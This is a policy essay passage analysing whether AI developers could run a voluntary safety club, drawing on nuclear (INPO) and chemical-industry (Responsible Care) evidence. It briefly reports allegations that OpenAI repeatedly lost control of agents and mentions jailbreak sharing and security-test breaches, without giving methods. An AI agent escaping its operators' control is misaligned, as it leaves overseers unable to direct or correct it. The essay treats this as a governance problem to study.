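An ordinary cartel makes money by selling less at a higher price, which works only if outsiders can't fill the gap. With open models so close behind, a few leading labs would find it hard to profit from a long slowdown. This gives customers some protection, but they would lose it if the labs also persuaded the government to hold everyone else back. David Sacks, a critic of Anthropic's approach to regulation, wrote on X that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap America against China (Fortune, 2026).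 Established labs could survive such queues more easily than new labs. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but its members lobby separately.

The risk also varies with what the club does. Warning other firms about a jailbreak takes nothing away from customers. Sharing the names of suspected copiers is riskier, because several labs might refuse to serve an innocent company on the same day and leave it without a supplier. The company should at least be able to see the accusation and appeal. A joint pause is the riskiest, so members should not be able to call one at will. An outside auditor could trigger a pause of fixed length when a published test is failed, with a competition authority's approval. Members would not discuss prices, customers or release plans unrelated to the failed test.

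A club could hurt smaller rivals even if it never paused anything. If membership required evaluations that cost $20 million a year, they would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would take a fifth of the revenue of a developer that brings in $100 million. If large customers then bought only from members, the safety standard would become a barrier to entry, even if nobody intended that. The club could avoid much of this by basing its fees on revenue and requiring the most expensive evaluations only for the most capable models, which small developers seldom build.

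Some leading labs may value a club because their rivals are outside it. An excluded developer that misses a warning will have a less secure product, and its customers may move to a member. The club could limit this by giving urgent warnings to everyone and keeping the rest for members, though this would make membership a little less valuable. It could also admit any developer that accepts its obligations and publish its reasons for rejecting an applicant. A leading lab that objected to those terms would probably want the club more for protection from competitors than for preventing accidents.

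## Could the other developers run a useful club without the leaders?

The other AI developers could probably run a useful club, but their own knowledge would not be enough to keep members in it. Without the leading labs, they would have less to teach one another, and they can already read much of what those labs know. The club would do more good by getting members to apply published research than by having them share their own, and it would be stronger if large customers insisted on membership. Members would still tend to learn late about hazards that first appear in the most capable models.

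### The pool without firm A

In the hypothetical industry with 100 hazards, firm A could prevent 80, B 50 and C 30. Suppose each firm knows everything the weaker firms know. If A stays out, B and C can pool only the 50 remedies that B knows. C learns 20 of them and B learns nothing, so B has the same reason to leave that A had. If B leaves too, C has nobody to learn from. In a larger industry, the pool could lose one firm at a time, because each departure leaves the best remaining firm with nothing to gain.

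B and C can pool more remedies if their knowledge is partly complementary. C had five remedies that neither A nor B knew. If C also has ten that A knows but B does not, B and C can pool 65.

| Items learned | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|
| Nested knowledge, A present | 30 | 50 |
| Nested knowledge, A absent | 0 | 20 |
| Partly complementary, A present | 45 | 65 |
| Partly complementary, A absent | 15 | 35 |

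In both cases, without A, each of the others misses the 30 remedies that only A knew. With partly complementary knowledge, that is two-thirds of what B would have learned but less than half of what C would have. B, the strongest remaining firm, loses the largest share, although it is the firm the club most needs to keep. B might still stay to learn the remaining 15 remedies. With nested knowledge, it would need another reason to stay, such as protection from C's accidents or a reputation for safety that customers would pay for.

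The table also assumes that A keeps its knowledge to itself, but the leading AI labs publish a good deal of theirs. If A published all 80 remedies, B would have 90 and C 85 without joining a club (assuming C knew none of the ten that B had and A lacked). B would then learn only five more from a club, and C ten. Both firms would end up knowing as much as if A had joined, but little of what they learned would come from the club.

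The club could do much more for a firm that doesn't apply most of what it reads. Of A's 80 published remedies, 55 would be new to C. If C applied only a fifth of those, or 11, getting it to apply the other 44 would help it far more than giving it the ten private remedies from B. A club of followers might therefore do better to copy INPO's evaluations than its exchange of reports.

### Who joined the chemical industry's club?

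Some of the best evidence on who joins a voluntary safety body comes from American chemical companies. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had damaged every company's reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme had more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress.

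In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members among about 1,500 firms, which owned 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996. They measured toxic emissions from the reports that American law requires, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more, even if its branch of the industry was fairly clean.

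Firms were more likely to belong to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in 1990 if they had dirty plants, operated in a dirty branch of the industry, were large, specialised in chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. They seem to have joined for two different reasons. A company like DuPont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it could gain from the programme even if others contributed nothing, while a heavy polluter could use membership to make itself look like other firms.

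Members then cleaned up no faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's tests, members improved more slowly, though the difference was not statistically significant once the tests allowed for lasting differences between firms. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

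Research on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Firms chose whether to join the programme, so members may already have differed from non-members. To separate the programme's effect from those differences, they predicted membership from the pressure that regulators put on each firm over pollution, assuming that this pressure did not itself affect accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

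That assumption may not hold, since a firm under pressure from regulators over pollution may also become more careful about safety. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead compared members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of their other estimate. Even so, they valued the savings at $180 million a year.

Responsible Care therefore seems to have attracted poor performers and still prevented some accidents. Attracting weak firms is a problem for a club meant to help them only if they benefit from its reputation while ignoring its advice. A club of trailing AI developers would also lack a member like DuPont, with enough at stake to keep contributing whatever the others did.

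### What expulsion changes

A hypothetical club's good name is worth $10 million a year to any member, and its dues are $1 million. On top of dues, meeting the club's standards costs a careful firm $2 million and a careless firm $15 million. The careful firm gains $7 million by joining. The careless firm would lose $6 million if it joined and met the standards, but would gain $9 million if it joined and ignored them.

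Now let the club catch and expel such a firm with probability *d*, so that it loses the year's benefit. Its expected gain in millions of dollars is:

10(1 − *d*) − 1

A careless firm's expected gain from joining stays above zero until *d*, the chance of getting caught, reaches 90 per cent, so the club would need almost perfect inspectors to keep careless firms out. If the club announces expulsions, and an expelled firm loses another $20 million in business, the expected gain falls to 9 − 30*d*. A careless firm then has no reason to join once *d* is above 30 per cent, so publicity can replace a good deal of inspection.

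Real trade associations differ a lot in how strict they are. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four associations' programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Lenox and Nash suspected that expulsion explained the difference, because the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members who broke the rules. But four programmes are too few to separate the effect of expulsion from that of the programmes' other differences.

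Chemical distributors, which buy from manufacturers and sell to other companies, had one of the stricter programmes. Their association suspended several firms for missing its first self-assessment deadline in 1992, according to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*. All later met the requirements and rejoined. In 1995 the association ended the memberships of three firms that would not let an outside company check their policies, and it ended nine more after voting in 1998 to require on-site audits. It never published the names, but suppliers could still ask whether a distributor had passed.

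The distributors accepted these audits because their suppliers were already inspecting them. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and each manufacturer did this differently, so a single audit saved the distributors work. Eighteen manufacturers later paid for closer inspections of sites that handled especially hazardous chemicals. The distributors had created a strict club without the biggest chemical companies as members, but much of the pressure to comply came from those companies.

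Outside audits without that kind of pressure may achieve less. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018). They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Because accidents are uncommon, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

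In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown. An AI club has no such licensing agency, so its members' customers would have to provide most of the pressure.

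Strict entry rules would also exclude the developers that most need help. A club could avoid this by admitting weak developers and expelling only those that fail to improve by a deadline. The chemical distributors similarly gave a company that failed its audit a year to correct the faults and made it pay for another inspection.

### Do the firms with most to learn want to join?

Weak firms readily joined Responsible Care when it required little of them, but INPO requires much more. Ho Nieh, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told E&E News that INPO's assessments of utilities are far more intrusive than anything his own agency does. Of the nine companies in the federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026.

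That figure overstates the start-ups' reluctance. Oklo hoped to join within the year, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open. Two companies replied without saying whether they planned to join, and two did not reply. INPO had also recruited other newcomers to its supplier programme, which had 11 members. E&E News counted seven of them as aspiring companies and four as established ones, such as Westinghouse. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies and begun talks with five more.

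The pilot companies may have held back partly because they were in a hurry. The government wanted the programme to produce working reactors by 4 July 2026, and most of the companies developing new reactors had never built one. An AI developer trying to catch up has a similar reason to put off anything that takes up its engineers' time.

Aalo's adviser also gave reasons specific to its reactors. INPO developed its methods for large plants, and Aalo wanted to know how the government would oversee very small ones before committing to join. Meanwhile, it would keep using INPO's best practices. Aalo evidently values the knowledge more than the membership, and since it can use those practices without joining, INPO's restrictions on nonmembers give it little reason to join.

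TerraPower's decision to join INPO itself in July does not show that the reluctant companies have changed their minds, because the company was already in the supplier programme in April and was not one of the nine.

The firms furthest behind may learn least, even if they join. King and Lenox cite an earlier study of 16 facilities, which found that Responsible Care had most influence on firms that already had some kind of environmental programme. Information also passed more easily between the more advanced firms. A developer with no safety staff has nobody to read a warning or turn it into a test. To reach such developers, a club would probably have to send them people, as INPO does.

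### Which AI developers could form one?

The possible members include smaller American and European companies, such as Mistral in France, and Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Many of them release their models' weights, but they have published little safety research to exchange. Outside the top three, only Meta and Alibaba had published any, according to the Future of Life Institute's count, and Meta already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

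Some developers outside the leading group already cooperate on open-source software. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, with dozens of companies and universities, to promote open AI development. Nvidia's alliance for open cyber-defence tools is similar. Anyone can use what these groups release, which makes their work more useful to the public but gives companies no reason to join a confidential pool and report their own failures there.

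Developers of open-weight models would have trouble contributing incident records in any case. A company that publishes its weights resembles a firm that designs reactors for others to run. The utilities that ran the plants reported faults to INPO, and the suppliers had a separate programme. A pool for open-weight models would need the cloud companies that host the models and the large businesses that use them. Those companies would see what went wrong and could tell developers who had never run the models themselves.

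Open-weight developers share some weaknesses. They can't close an abuser's account or withdraw a faulty copy, so they need protections that still work after a stranger modifies the model. Leading labs that keep their weights secret have less reason to work on such protections, so trailing developers may know things about them that the leaders don't. A fault in one published model can also spread to others, because companies often build new models on another developer's weights.

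The timing of a warning matters more for these developers than for labs that run their own services. If one of them finds a flaw before the others release their models, they can all correct it. After release, a detailed warning may help attackers more than it helps users who never install the corrected version. The club would therefore do best to focus on shared tests that members run before release.

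Chinese membership is a harder problem. The club would lack several of the best-known open-weight developers without Chinese companies, but if they joined, American members might worry about export controls or about handing attack methods to a foreign rival. WANO exchanges reports across borders in nuclear power, but a report of a reactor fault is much less useful to another country's hackers than a working jailbreak. Members could perhaps share test results and general warnings with everyone and keep attack methods within smaller groups.

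### Benefits other than knowledge

Open-weight developers share a risk that the leading labs face only partly. A serious attack using one open model could persuade a government to restrict all open models. The companies that signed the letter against a ban in July evidently saw this danger. They might support a club that made such an attack less likely, even if they learned nothing from it.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that a club can reduce this kind of harm. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to other companies after a major crisis, then less once the industry had set up its own regulatory body. This could be because the public thought better of the industry, whether or not its members deserved it. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people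 see a problem instead of solving it. If an open-weight club mainly reassured politicians, it might save its members from a ban without making anyone else safer.

A club might also offer its members a certificate. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and outlined three that AI might adopt. They judged that a certificate run by the industry would give firms the weakest incentive of the three to take part, because going without one would mainly hurt a firm's reputation. They also expected an industry body to set lenient rules to avoid scaring firms away, though companies that had helped write the rules might follow them more sincerely.

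The incentive would be weaker still without the leaders. If OpenAI and Anthropic had no certificate either, customers would have little reason to treat the lack of one as a bad sign. The certificate would matter only if buyers required it. Under Mitch and colleagues' second scheme, the American government could use only models from developers it has authorised. A large bank or a cloud company could set a similar condition for any model it hosts, much as the chemical manufacturers did for their distributors. Such requirements would attract developers that want those customers, but would give no incentive to developers that give their models away.

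### Can followers learn in time from the leaders' mistakes?

Perrigo estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by three to six months. If that is right, the developers of open-weight models have that long to prepare for a hazard that appears at a certain level of capability, provided the leaders tell the public about it promptly.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed security-test breaches that went back to April, which shows how narrow this margin can be. A developer four months behind Anthropic would have heard just before its own models reached Anthropic's April level, and one three months behind would probably have heard too late.

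Four months is a long time to fix a fault that is known and easy to measure, since any developer can download the software that Anthropic's automated researchers used to find remedies within two days. However, estimates of the lag measure general capability. A trailing model could be only weeks behind in hacking and a year behind in something else, so a developer that relied on the average could be unprepared for its model's hacking ability.

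The main argument against a followers' club is that it would depend on the leaders to learn about the newest dangers. A leading lab may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and nobody outside would see what went wrong in that time. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, a club that read every public statement would have missed about two-thirds of the times the company lost control of agents.

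INPO started from reports that utilities had to file with the government, so it did not rely on voluntary disclosure. If a law made leading labs report serious incidents, and an agency passed on the technical details, a followers' club could do the same work without any leaders as members. It would sort the reports, turn the important ones into tests and check that its members had run them. Without such a law, the club would still be useful against known faults, but it would offer little protection from a danger that only one or two labs had seen.

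### Could the leaders join later?

In the example with partly complementary knowledge, A would learn 15 remedies by joining B and C later, the same number as if it had joined at the start. B and C would each learn 30. The club's success could even weaken A's reason to join, because A's membership would then do less to make B and C safer.

The club could still gain something that A wants. Reports from hundreds of companies running many different models would cover failures that no single lab's customers had met. Customers might also come to expect every developer to hold the club's certificate. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would have to be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association, whose members included some of the largest chemical companies, then had to try to convince the two carmakers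 that Responsible Care was just as good, and Ford remained sceptical, according to Nash. If large buyers of AI adopted the followers' standard first, the leaders could likewise have to convince them that their own standards were just as good.

This would be much less likely if the club had a poor reputation. Lenox suggests that some clean chemical firms stayed out of Responsible Care because membership could have harmed their reputations. A leading lab would have similar doubts about a club whose members were known for ignoring its advice. It might prefer to help from outside, as the 18 chemical manufacturers did when they paid for inspections of their distributors.

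The club might also gain a leader if one of its members overtook the labs in front. That member would then have A's reason to leave. The club could guard against this by requiring a year's notice, during which the member would have to keep reporting. Since the lead usually changes hands within a couple of months, most new leaders would lose it long before the year ended.
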